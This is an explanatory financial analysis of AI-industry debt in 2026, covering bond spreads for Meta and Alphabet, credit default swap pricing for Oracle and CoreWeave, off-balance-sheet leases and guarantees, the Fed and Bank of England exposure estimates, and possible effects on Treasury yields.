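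The test is imperfect because first-time borrowers often pay a little extra, and global funds may already have reached their limit for Meta by buying its dollar bonds. But supply alone doesn't explain the gap well, because Alphabet also sold more bonds than Meta across all currencies in 2026.

Meta's bonds yield more than Alphabet's, and the gap grows with maturity, from 0.27 to 0.77 percentage points. Ehsan suggests that lenders charge Meta most for the distant years, when AI returns are hardest to forecast. But the ratio between the two companies' spreads changes much less, and nearly all borrowers pay higher spreads on longer debt. The pattern shows that lenders consider Meta riskier than Alphabet at every maturity, but it is weaker evidence that they are particularly worried about the 2040s.

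A year earlier, lenders had charged Meta only slightly more than Alphabet. Meta's 40-year dollar bonds paid a spread of 110 basis points in October 2025, 15 more than Alphabet's the following February. The difference was also 15 basis points on ten-year bonds, with Meta paying 78, according to fi-desk's *Origination*, and Alphabet paying 63.

Comparing Alphabet with Meta gives a rough estimate of how much of the increase in Meta's spread came from the supply of new bonds. Alphabet's spread on 40-year debt rose by 35 basis points between February and August, and its ratings still had stable outlooks in November. If that rise was due entirely to the crowded market, supply accounts for about 35 of the nearly 90 points added to Meta's 30-year spread, and Meta's own finances account for the other 55. Supply's share may be smaller, because Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative by the summer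 and lenders may have charged for that too. It could also be larger, because the market became more crowded between August and November.

Microsoft's spread is less helpful for distinguishing between the two explanations. Its new 30-year bond had a spread of 95 basis points, compared with 220 for Meta's five days later. Microsoft had sold fewer bonds than its rivals and also had the strongest finances, so both explanations predict a lower spread.

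The extra interest has done little to discourage borrowing. An additional half a percentage point on €9 billion costs Meta €45 million a year, which is tiny compared with its capital expenditure of at least $135 billion.

### Why average spreads hardly changed

The Federal Reserve found little change across the market as a whole. Its May 2026 Financial Stability Report, using data to April 23, described corporate bond spreads as low by historical standards, according to Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026). In the November report, the Fed found that investment-grade spreads had changed little and that corporate spreads were still below their long-run median. High-yield spreads had reportedly risen slightly, and Treasury yields significantly.

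This is compatible with a large increase for a few companies, because they make up a small part of the average. Suppose AI borrowers account for a tenth of all investment-grade bonds in circulation. If their average spread rises from 76 to 115 basis points and everyone else stays at 76, the overall average only reaches 80:

0.1 × 115 + 0.9 × 76 ≈ 80

Reuters' overall average in October was lower, at 78 basis points. On the same assumption, companies outside AI were paying a spread of about 74, slightly less than the market average the previous December. Investors who had bought enough AI debt may have turned to other companies, and Reuters reported strong bidding for those companies' bonds in September. High Treasury yields probably also helped keep spreads low, because when the government pays more than 5%, insurers and pension funds can earn the income they need from ordinary corporate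 bonds without a wide spread.

The worldwide average spread on corporate bonds, however, reached 129 basis points on October 23, which suggests that AI companies weren't the only ones paying more that month. An average that high probably includes riskier borrowers than the US investment-grade market does, so it doesn't contradict the Fed.

The Fed's average will also become more sensitive to AI borrowing. AI borrowing accounted for about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies in 2026, so its share of outstanding bonds is growing. If that share doubled from a tenth to a fifth, the same widening would raise the average by about 8 basis points instead of 4.

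## Oracle, CoreWeave and the price of insurance against default

Oracle and CoreWeave both spend far more on data centers than they take in, and neither has the reserves of Alphabet or Microsoft. The price of credit default swaps, which traders use to track the risk of default, reached record highs for Oracle and several other AI borrowers in mid-October 2026.

### How a credit default swap works

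A credit default swap is a contract between two outside parties about a company's debts, and it usually runs for five years. The buyer pays the seller a yearly premium in quarterly installments. If the company goes bankrupt or fails to pay its debts, the seller makes up the loss on an agreed amount of the company's bonds, and the premiums stop.

Suppose a bank buys insurance on $10 million of Oracle bonds at 288 basis points, or $288,000 a year. If Oracle defaults, dealers hold an auction to settle what the bonds are worth. If the price is 40 cents on the dollar, the bank receives $6 million.

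A cut in Oracle's rating to junk would not trigger a payment, but the buyer of a swap can profit without a default if the premium rises. Someone who insured $10 million of Oracle debt in November 2025, when the premium was 80 basis points, pays $80,000 a year. By early December 2026, a new buyer had to pay about $385,000 a year for the same coverage. The owner of the old contract, which had four years left, could sell it for roughly $1 million. The buyer doesn't have to own any Oracle bonds, so hedge funds can use swaps to bet that a company's credit will get worse.

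Banks have a more practical reason to buy protection on Oracle. When a developer builds a data center for Oracle to rent, banks lend the construction money and expect Oracle's rent to repay it. In late 2025, a group of banks arranged a loan of about $18 billion for a campus in New Mexico where Oracle will supply computing power to OpenAI. A bank that lends $1 billion to such a project depends heavily on one tenant. It may need months to sell part of the loan to other lenders, but it can buy swaps on Oracle the same day. The hedge is imperfect because the swap pays only if Oracle defaults, not if construction runs late or over budget.

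Treasury & Risk (2025) reported in December that banks with construction loans linked to Oracle were buying these swaps, as were hedge funds and other investors who feared Oracle's rating might fall to junk. Jigar Patel, a strategist at Barclays, counted about $9.2 billion of trading in the ten weeks to December 5, up from $410 million in the same period of 2024.

### From a premium to a chance of default

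A seller of protection breaks even on average if the yearly premium equals the expected loss, the same quantity calculated earlier for Meta's bonds. Solving that formula for the chance of default gives:

yearly default rate ≈ premium / (1 − recovery rate)

The recovery rate is the share of their money that bondholders get back after a default. Traders usually assume 40% for ordinary unsecured bonds. For Oracle in mid-October, the sum is

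2.88% / (1 − 0.4) = 4.8% a year

Five years at 4.8% do not quite add up to 24%, because a company that defaults in the second year can't default again in the fourth. Allowing for that, the chance of a default within five years is

1 − e^(−5 × 0.048) ≈ 21%

The premiums below are from Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (October 15, 2026). The other two columns come from the formula, with a 40% recovery rate.

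| Company | Premium (basis points) | Implied default rate per year | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 288 | 4.8% | 21% |
| SoftBank | 424 | 7.1% | 30% |
| CoreWeave | Above 1,000 | At least 16.7% | At least 57% |

Swaps on Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also reached records, at much lower prices than Oracle's. The records for Meta and Alphabet mean less because their swaps hardly traded before late 2025.

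Unlike the other two borrowers in the table, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, borrows to buy stakes in technology companies, including a large one in OpenAI. It can repay its debts by selling those stakes, so its lenders depend on how much the stakes would sell for. Oracle and CoreWeave both sell computing power to OpenAI, so bad news about OpenAI can raise the price of swaps on all three companies' debt.

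Published estimates of CoreWeave's implied chance of default within five years are a little higher than 57%. Econbrowser quotes The Economist as putting it above 60%, and Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) puts it at nearly 63%, up from about 30% a year earlier. The simplest explanation is that the premium was already well past 1,000 basis points. The formula gives 60% at 1,100.

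CoreWeave's bond yields imply about the same premium. An investor who buys a bond and insures it with a swap holds something close to a Treasury, so the swap premium should roughly match the bond's spread over Treasuries. On October 15 CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded just over 16% and Treasuries about 5%, a spread of about 1,100 basis points.

Another possible explanation is a different recovery rate. At 50% recovery instead of 40%, a premium of exactly 1,000 basis points implies a 63% chance of default. The implied chance rises with the recovery rate because each default costs the seller less, so defaults must happen more often to justify the same premium. CoreWeave's recovery rate could easily be lower than 40%, because other lenders have first claim on many of its chips and customer contracts. At 20% recovery, the same premium implies a 46% chance of default.

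### Why these figures are too high

Part of a swap premium, like part of a bond's spread, is payment for bearing risk, so sellers of protection almost certainly expect fewer defaults than the formula implies. Suppose a fund thinks Oracle has a 2% chance of defaulting each year, and that a default would cost the fund $6 million on every $10 million insured. Its expected loss is 1.2% a year, or 120 basis points. It won't sell protection for 120, because it would bear the risk without making any profit on average. If it charges 288 basis points, the extra 168 are payment for bearing risk. The formula counts the whole premium as expected loss, so it gives a 4.8% annual chance of default instead of 2%.

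Nobody can observe how a real premium divides between the two. S&P rates Oracle BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Historically, fewer than 5% of companies with that rating have defaulted within five years. Payment for risk explains some of the gap between 5% and 21%, but traders may also think Oracle's rating is too generous.

Thin trading can push the price up further. Suppose a bank wants to hedge half of a $1 billion construction loan. In the autumn of 2024, its $500 million order would have been larger than all the trading in Oracle swaps over ten weeks. A year later, it would still have been more than half of an average week's trading. A dealer who sells that much protection has to find other investors to take over the risk, and raises the price to attract them. The premium can therefore jump without any new information about Oracle.

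Many investors also buy Oracle swaps because they are worried about AI in general. John Lloyd, who heads global credit at a fund manager, said in March that the swaps had become a key measure of AI risk, according to GMT8 Press. He said their rise reflected how much borrowing AI requires more than a negative view of Oracle's own business. Price moves in October support his view. Oracle's swaps had barely moved since their October 8 record and stood at about 262 basis points on October 13. They then rose 26 basis points overnight, on a day when the selling centered on CoreWeave.

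### Oracle's debts and its largest customer

Oracle still has problems of its own. It owes about $125 billion and doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of fiscal 2028, which runs from December 2027 to May 2028, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). Its shares had fallen 47% in 2026 by the end of November.

S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- in July. According to 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, S&P said it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would have to spend before its AI investments paid off. The same outlet reported that S&P had named OpenAI as a credit risk. Oracle is borrowing to build data centers for a small number of very large customers. If OpenAI can't pay for the computing power it has ordered, Oracle would still owe its lenders and landlords, and would have to find another customer for the enormous buildings.

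Oracle's S&P rating is one step above junk. In July Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade debt, more than any other company outside finance. Bloomberg bases index membership on the middle of the three main agencies' ratings, so a cut by S&P alone would not remove Oracle. If a second agency also cut Oracle to junk, its bonds would leave the index, and funds barred from holding junk bonds would have to sell.

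Oracle has responded mainly by promising to protect its credit rating and by selling shares. Co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said in December 2025 that the company was committed to staying investment grade. On February 1, 2026, after its debt had been trading like junk for weeks, Oracle announced that it would raise about $25 billion from shares that year as well as borrowing. Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026) reported that Oracle's bonds and shares rose the next day and that its $25 billion bond sale drew record demand.

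The relief was short, and by late March the price of the swaps was back at a record. In early November Oracle again combined a $10 billion bond sale with $10 billion of stock, but the price of the swaps kept rising. Judging by S&P's complaint, one reason may be that whenever investors raise their estimate of what Oracle has to spend, the shares it has already sold cover a smaller part of the total.

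According to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025), Bank of America described Oracle's swap price as a warning sign in November 2025, when it was less than a third of its October 2026 level. A month later, Cooper reported for Reuters that disappointing results had pushed the price to its highest in at least five years. The last two prices in the table come from 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) and *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026). The third column again assumes 40% recovery.

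| Date | Oracle premium (basis points) | Implied chance of default in five years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | 80 | 6% | Axios |
| December 11, 2025 | 139 | 11% | Cooper |
| March 27, 2026 | 198 | 15% | 赵 |
| October 14, 2026 | 288 | 21% | Reuters |
| November 25, 2026 | 356 | 26% | 东方财富网 |
| December 4, 2026 | 385 | 27% | 东方财富网 |

The sources use different data providers, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall rise is far too large to be explained by this. By the end of November the premium was almost twice its peak in the 2008 financial crisis.

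The December 4 record had a clearer cause than October's. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% that day after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters story. If OpenAI's fourth quarter ends in December, the reports must describe a projected shortfall, since the quarter had almost four weeks left. The yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47%, compared with 5.85% on the five-year bonds Meta had sold a month earlier.

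### What happened to CoreWeave on October 14

CoreWeave grew from three data centers to 51 in four years and paid for much of that with debt. By October it owed nearly $50 billion. Analysts expected it to take in almost $13 billion in 2026 and lose $2.13 billion, while the company forecast capital expenditure of $35 billion to $39 billion. Its critics point out that its chips lose value whenever Nvidia brings out a better generation, so it may have to spend heavily on new chips before it has paid off the old ones.

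On Tuesday, October 13, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart on X showing that the yield on a $1.25 billion CoreWeave bond had briefly passed 15%. Elon Musk replied "Yikes". On Wednesday CoreWeave's shares fell by about 15.5%, Oracle's by 8.8%, and those of Dell, which sells servers to neoclouds, by about 11%. *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026) links the fall to the chart.

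The chart probably drew attention to the selling more than it caused it, since it showed a drop in the bond's price that had already happened. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found the immediate cause hard to identify. They note that Wednesday was the bonds' second day of heavy selling and that semiconductor shares had been falling for six sessions. On Wednesday morning, the government also reported higher inflation for September than economists had expected. The yield on ten-year Treasuries briefly rose above 5.3%, and a sharp rise in Treasury yields often leads investors to sell corporate bonds too. The rise had reversed by the end of the day, apparently because investors frightened by the fall in AI shares were buying Treasuries for safety.

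Rising interest rates matter more to CoreWeave than to most companies because it has to keep borrowing. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at PitchBook, told Axios that investors were worried about debt "that will need to be refinanced at punishingly high rates". CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 fell to 77 cents on the dollar. Its shares lost 25% over the week, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026).

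CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff in a memo that the market was acting irrationally and that the company's backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations". The backlog is the revenue CoreWeave expects from signed contracts, much of it from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. It stood at $104 billion in June, about twice the company's debt, and had grown to about $132.5 billion by its November results.

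The comparison makes CoreWeave look stronger than it is, because not all of its revenue will be available to repay lenders. The company has to pay for electricity, staff and more chips before it can deliver what it has sold. EconoTimes also notes that part of the backlog depends on CoreWeave having the capacity and providing the service on time. The contracts also depend on customers being able to pay, and one of those customers is again OpenAI.

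### CoreWeave's plan to borrow differently

On November 10 CoreWeave reported quarterly revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, and a net loss of $709 million. Its net interest expense, $846 million according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), was 23% of revenue.

CoreWeave's interest comes to about $3.4 billion a year, or roughly 7% of its debt. That rate is less than half of what its bonds yielded in October, because most of the debt was issued before the fall in bond prices or is secured by specific assets. The interest cost rises only as CoreWeave refinances old debt or borrows more. It has about $11 billion of principal to repay in 2027, and replacing all of that at 16% instead of 7% would add about $1 billion a year in interest. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley,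 2026) reports that the company forecasts adjusted operating income of about $1.3 billion for 2026.

CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that at current yields the parent company didn't intend to sell any more unsecured debt through 2027. It would instead rely on loans tied to individual customer contracts, credit from equipment suppliers, its own cash flow and advance payments from customers, including about $9 billion over the following three months.

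CoreWeave's debt grew by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's study of the company's filings. The parent's senior and convertible notes, which it now plans to avoid, made up $14.5 billion of that. Customers' advance payments added only $3.5 billion to its cash over the same period, so the $9 billion it expects in three months would be a large increase. Advance payments also reduce what customers will pay later, when the loans fall due.

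CoreWeave's loans tied to customer contracts are much cheaper. The company creates a separate subsidiary for each deal, and the customer's payments go toward repaying that deal's loan before any cash reaches the parent. A later Cape Fear Advisors post, *CoreWeave* (2026), reports that the company expected its next loan of this kind to cost between 7% and 7.5%. Bloomberg reported that a Meta contract and chips would back about $4.5 billion of borrowing. Lenders to that deal rely mainly on Meta to pay, although Meta's obligation depends on CoreWeave delivering the service.

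Holders of the parent's bonds are in a weaker position because they are paid from what is left after the subsidiaries make the payments on their own loans. The parent also guarantees most of those loans and has to cover the part of the equipment cost that they don't, which is 30% or more under the newest facility. If cash runs short, the bondholders are likely to be hurt first. More borrowing through the subsidiaries can therefore lower CoreWeave's interest bill and still make its existing bonds riskier.

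Investors remain divided about CoreWeave. Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, which owns shares in the company, argued that the critics were wrong (Edwards 2026, *CoreWeave investor explains*). An analyst quoted in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina 2026) called the company "a structurally challenged business". The shares rose by more than 5% in late trading after the November results, but the price of the swaps still reached a record 1,314 basis points on November 25, according to Prior (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal. Prior gives the implied chance of default as 68%. The formula gives about 67% assuming the usual 40% recovery for bondholders, and 56% if they would recover only 20%.

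## Leases, guarantees and separate companies that do not count as debt

CoreWeave can borrow at about 7% against a contract with Meta because its lenders expect Meta to pay. Data-center developers borrow in much the same way against rent promised by a large technology company. Either the developer or a company set up for the project owes the debt. It does not appear as debt in the tenant's accounts, although the tenant's rent will repay it.

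### From a lease to a bond

Meta agreed to rent its data center campus in El Paso, Texas, before construction was finished. Rent promised by a company with an AA- rating is far better security for a loan than a half-built data center, which earns nothing and which few other companies could use.

The BlackRock-linked borrower, Sopaipilla Investor, is a special-purpose vehicle, which is a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. Its $12.55 billion of bonds could not have earned an A+ rating without Meta's promise to pay rent for 20 years, because the company is new and has only one unfinished building.

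If 20 equal yearly payments had to repay the whole debt at its yield of about 7.5%, each would come to about $1.23 billion:

12.55 × 0.075 / (1 − 1.075⁻²⁰) ≈ 1.23

That adds up to $24.6 billion over 20 years. The actual rent will differ because Meta starts paying only when the campus is ready and because the owners also want a return on their own money.

If Meta had sold the bonds itself, its reported debt would have risen by $12.55 billion that day. Under US accounting rules, a tenant reports promised rent only in the notes to its accounts until the landlord makes the building available. The tenant then records the lease as a liability, valued at what the future rent payments are worth today (their present value). Many measures of debt exclude this liability.

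A company has to include a vehicle's own debts in its accounts if it controls the decisions that most affect the vehicle's results and also takes a significant share of its gains or losses. Tenants usually avoid this by leaving most of the ownership and the main decisions to outside funds.

A shorter lease also creates a smaller liability, because a tenant counts only the years it is reasonably certain to stay. When Meta announced Hyperion, its Louisiana project, in October 2025, it said the first lease would run for four years, with options to extend. At a yearly rent of $1.23 billion and a discount rate of 6%, a four-year lease creates a liability of about $4.3 billion, compared with about $14.1 billion for a 20-year lease.

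### Guarantees on buildings and chips

A four-year lease alone would be a bad basis for a 20-year loan, so Meta also gave the Louisiana project a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount.

Suppose a tenant guarantees that a campus will be worth $6 billion after eight years, and caps its payment at $4 billion. If the tenant leaves and the campus is worth $3.5 billion, the tenant pays the owners $2.5 billion. If the campus is worth only $1 billion, the shortfall is $5 billion, but the tenant pays $4 billion and the owners or their lenders lose the remaining $1 billion.

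Meta's guarantees were capped at $28 billion in mid-2026, according to *How to Read an AI Headline*, a study of company filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Meta has recorded none of this as a liability. It wrote of the Louisiana guarantee that "payments are not probable", and accounting rules generally don't require a company to record such a loss until payment is probable.

That judgment could change quickly. Meta is most likely to give up a data center if demand for AI falls, when few other tenants will want it and its value will have fallen. The guarantee would then become expensive just as Meta's own AI business was doing badly.

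Chip makers give similar guarantees on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI systems run on. An AI company borrows to buy GPUs and offers them as security. The manufacturer promises that the GPUs will keep a certain value, which makes the lender more willing to lend. The Fed found that GPU makers often do this, according to 樊. The guarantee creates a conflict for the manufacturer, because each better chip it releases makes the guaranteed ones worth less.

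By mid-2026, Alphabet had given $43.8 billion of what it calls credit backstops to data-center vehicles, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A backstop is a promise to pay if somebody else doesn't, and it can help developers with weaker credit get cheaper loans.

### Contracts to pay for unused services

A take-or-pay contract commits a buyer to pay for an agreed quantity even if it uses less. A hyperscaler might promise a power company $200 million a year for 15 years, which it would owe even if its data center stood half empty. The power company can use the contract to get a bank loan to build a power plant.

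A contract to buy electricity or chips differs from debt because the company pays as they are delivered, whereas a company that has sold a bond has already received the money and must repay it. The contract is an ordinary cost of doing business as long as the company needs what it ordered. If it no longer does, it still has to pay, and the contract becomes almost as heavy a burden as a loan.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

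In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer or guarantees its debts, and the customer buys the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales that it funded itself, and in effect it has swapped chips for a stake in the developer. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both the stake and the future sales.

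Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also current or planned investors. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in the company and sell it computing power, Cape Fear Advisors notes, while Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to invest. The sales are real, since Anthropic uses the computing power to serve paying customers, but the investments make it harder to tell how much it could buy without its suppliers' money.

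On August 17, 2026, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations at an Ohio campus that SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, is building for OpenAI. The sum is more than four times what Nvidia raised in its June bond sale. Nvidia would have to pay if the tenant became insolvent or failed to pay what it owed. The guarantee takes effect in stages as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years.

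SoftBank backs the developer, SB Energy, and also owns a stake in the tenant, OpenAI. The guarantor, Nvidia, is one of the main suppliers of AI chips. All three are better off if OpenAI grows. If OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, SoftBank's stake would lose value, SB Energy would need a new tenant, and Nvidia would owe money under the guarantee while probably selling fewer chips. The guarantee formally gives SB Energy a second source of repayment, but Nvidia's finances would weaken in the same crisis as OpenAI's.

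### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Fed tried to add up these commitments in its Financial Stability Report of November 13, in a section called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". The Fed found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed’s first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*. It also found more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. The figures run to the second quarter of 2026.

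The Fed did not publish a full breakdown. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from each company's filing nearest June 30 and arrived at $3.18 trillion:

| Commitment | Federal Reserve | Cape Fear Advisors | Some of the largest amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | More than $1 trillion | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329.1 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | More than $2 trillion, together with guarantees | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707.0 billion; Nvidia, $279 billion |
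| Guarantees and backstops | Included in the row above | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51.4 billion; Broadcom, $29 billion; Meta, $28 billion |

Guarantees for other companies are the commitments most likely to produce a sudden loss, but they make up only about 4% of the $3 trillion total. Most of the total is rent and orders that the seven companies intend to pay in the normal course of business. The 4% figure excludes Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which came after the filings Cape Fear Advisors used. Adding it nearly doubles the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7% of the total.

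Some of the money is unrelated to AI. Alphabet's $707 billion includes contracts for content, presumably for YouTube, as well as for chips and energy. The total may also count some products twice. For instance, Alphabet designs AI chips with Broadcom. If Alphabet has ordered chips from Broadcom, and Broadcom has ordered the manufacturing of those chips, the total may include both orders.

The $3 trillion leaves out other commitments, such as the rent OpenAI owes in Ohio, because the Fed's seven companies don't include OpenAI, CoreWeave or the developers that build data centers.

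### Why the $3 trillion can't simply be added to debt

The Fed warned that its figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. In an undiscounted total, a dollar due in 2045 counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow, even though a company earning 6% a year needs to set aside only about 31 cents today to pay $1 in 20 years.

If Meta had itself borrowed the $12.55 billion for El Paso, its accounts would show $12.55 billion of debt, because a company's debt doesn't include the interest it will owe in later years. If Meta commits to the same payments as rent under a 20-year lease, the undiscounted total is $24.6 billion. The lease looks almost twice as large as the debt, even though Meta pays the same amount in both cases.

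A similar adjustment gives a rough idea of what the Fed's leases are worth. Assume $1 trillion of rent in 15 equal yearly payments, with the first due in three years, and a discount rate of 6%. Each payment is $66.7 billion, and their present value is

66.7/1.06³ + 66.7/1.06⁴ + … + 66.7/1.06¹⁷ ≈ 576

or about $576 billion. That is still a very large addition to the roughly $800 billion of debt that the seven companies report. Longer leases or a higher discount rate would make it smaller.

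Even after discounting, guarantees aren't comparable with debt, because the companies may never have to pay them. Fed governor Michael Barr called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value" in his Milan speech. If a company guarantees $10 billion and has a 5% chance of having to pay all of it, the expected cost is $500 million, but the Fed's total would include the full $10 billion. The full amount is a poor estimate of what the companies will pay, but it is useful for judging how bad a crisis could get, since many guarantees could fall due together.

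The total can also include two obligations on the same property. Meta owes rent on its Louisiana campus and has guaranteed the campus's value, and it adds the two when calculating its maximum exposure. Cape Fear Advisors points out that this is correct for a maximum, because Meta could have to pay both.

### The Bank of England's $4 trillion

On November 26, two weeks after the Fed's report, the Bank of England estimated hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This covers debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The Fed's $3 trillion estimate excludes debt, which explains part of the difference.

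They also cover different companies. The Bank's list is Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The Fed's list includes two chip designers, Nvidia and Broadcom, instead of SpaceX.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Total | More than $3 trillion | Just over $4 trillion |
| Companies | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX |
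| Debt already issued | Not included | Included |
| Leases | Only those not yet begun | Included; may cover leases already running |
| Purchase contracts and guarantees | Included | Included |

The filings allow a rough comparison of Cape Fear Advisors' total with the Bank's. Without Nvidia's supply contracts and guarantees and Broadcom's guarantees, Cape Fear Advisors' total falls to about $2.87 trillion. Adding the seven companies' $800 billion of debt brings it to about $3.7 trillion. This is an upper limit for the five companies on both lists, because the $800 billion includes Nvidia's and Broadcom's debt. At least $300 billion of the Bank's figure must therefore come from other sources, probably including SpaceX, leases already in use and contracts signed after June.

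The $3 trillion and the $4 trillion include most of the same leases and contracts, so adding them together would count those twice.

### Flexibility or hidden borrowing

The companies have good reasons to use these arrangements. Nobody knows how much computing power AI will need in 2035, and Meta presented its short leases in Louisiana as a way to stay flexible. It can renew them if it still needs the campus, or leave and pay what it owes under the guarantee, up to the cap. Outside owners provide some of the money and share the risk. Long contracts also help companies secure chips and electricity when both are scarce, because a supplier is unlikely to build a factory or power plant without a committed buyer.

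The companies can also reply that they haven't hidden anything. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's total within weeks from public filings. The rating agencies read those filings too, and S&P cited future rent as a reason when it lowered its outlook on Meta.

Critics object that a strong company can take on risk in this way without looking more indebted. The Fed says the arrangements let companies with strong credit support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of those companies. Barr said the commitments have also grown faster than recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Most of the increase in obligations therefore does not appear in debt figures.

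The strength of this objection depends on how much risk the outside investors have taken. If Meta could leave El Paso at little cost, lenders would judge the bonds mainly by the value of the buildings. S&P's rating, only one step below Meta's own, suggests that S&P expects Meta to pay in almost any circumstances. If so, Meta has gained less flexibility than the structure appears to give it, and the bonds are economically close to its own debt.

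Meta also paid more to borrow this way. The structure and a weak market added roughly one percentage point to the El Paso yield, or about $125 million a year on $12.55 billion. Some of that may be a fair price for the option to leave. But that option is worth less the more fully Meta guarantees the lenders against its departure, and more of the extra cost then goes toward keeping the debt out of its accounts.

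The charge of secrecy is more convincing against the vehicles and their lenders than against the seven companies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". EconoTimes, reporting the Bank's findings, says that one large company can be an investor, a customer and a supplier in the same project, and that joint ventures and special-purpose vehicles make it hard to see who ultimately bears the risk. The Bank also warned that off-balance-sheet arrangements make it harder to judge whether companies could afford their future liabilities, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

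Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said on November 10 that complex AI financing makes it harder to gauge counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a contract fails to pay, according to EconoTimes. A lender to the Ohio campus, for example, has to judge the creditworthiness of OpenAI, SB Energy and Nvidia, and how likely they are to get into trouble together.

This uncertainty can do damage before anyone defaults. Barr warned that it can worsen selloffs, because investors who can't tell which funds or companies hold the risk may sell all of them.

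## Whether AI borrowing pushes up US interest rates

The ten-year Treasury yield passed 5.3% at the start of October 2026, its highest level since 2002. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial blamed this partly on investors choosing bonds such as Microsoft's over Treasuries. Chris Della Fave of Post Oak Group told AFP that, because of AI debt, he "wouldn't expect the yields to dramatically reduce" even if the war and the oil market settled down.

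In January, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was already asking who would buy all the new corporate bonds and how they would affect Treasury rates, according to GlobeSt (2026). By August, many investors and analysts agreed that AI debt was playing a growing role in pushing up Treasury yields, according to *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026), a Bloomberg story in National Mortgage News.

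Economists call it crowding out when one borrower's interest rate rises because another is drawing on the same savings. The term usually describes governments crowding out companies, so some investors call the 2026 version "reverse crowding out".

AI borrowing could raise Treasury yields in three ways. Investors might buy AI bonds with money they would otherwise have lent to the government. Spending on data centers might raise the whole economy's demand for savings, however companies pay for it. Or companies might sell so many very long-term bonds that investors want a higher return for holding any long-term bond, including a Treasury.

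### Company bonds instead of Treasuries

The best evidence for Malek's argument would be records showing that investors bought fewer Treasuries because they were buying AI bonds. The closest available figures, from Yardeni Research, show that private foreign investors bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds and $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds in the year to about August, according to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026).

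These figures are weak evidence of crowding out. Foreign investors were adding to their holdings of both, and the $390 billion covers every kind of US company. The figures also do not show how many Treasuries foreign investors would have bought without AI bonds.

Ed Yardeni, who runs the firm, also cites the spread between corporate and Treasury yields. Sales of US investment-grade corporate bonds reached about $1.36 trillion in the first seven months of 2026, up 27% on a year earlier. So much new supply would normally widen the spread, but on average it barely moved. In a note quoted by Ma (2026) in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, Yardeni concludes that Treasury yields "have had to rise to clear the market".

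But spreads would also have stayed narrow if war and inflation had pushed up Treasury yields and corporate yields had followed. Spreads also widened for the AI companies, which the average doesn't show. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that wider spreads make these companies' bonds compete less directly with government debt. An investor may treat an Alphabet bond as nearly the same as a Treasury if it pays 0.3 percentage points more, but is less likely to if it pays 1.3 points more.

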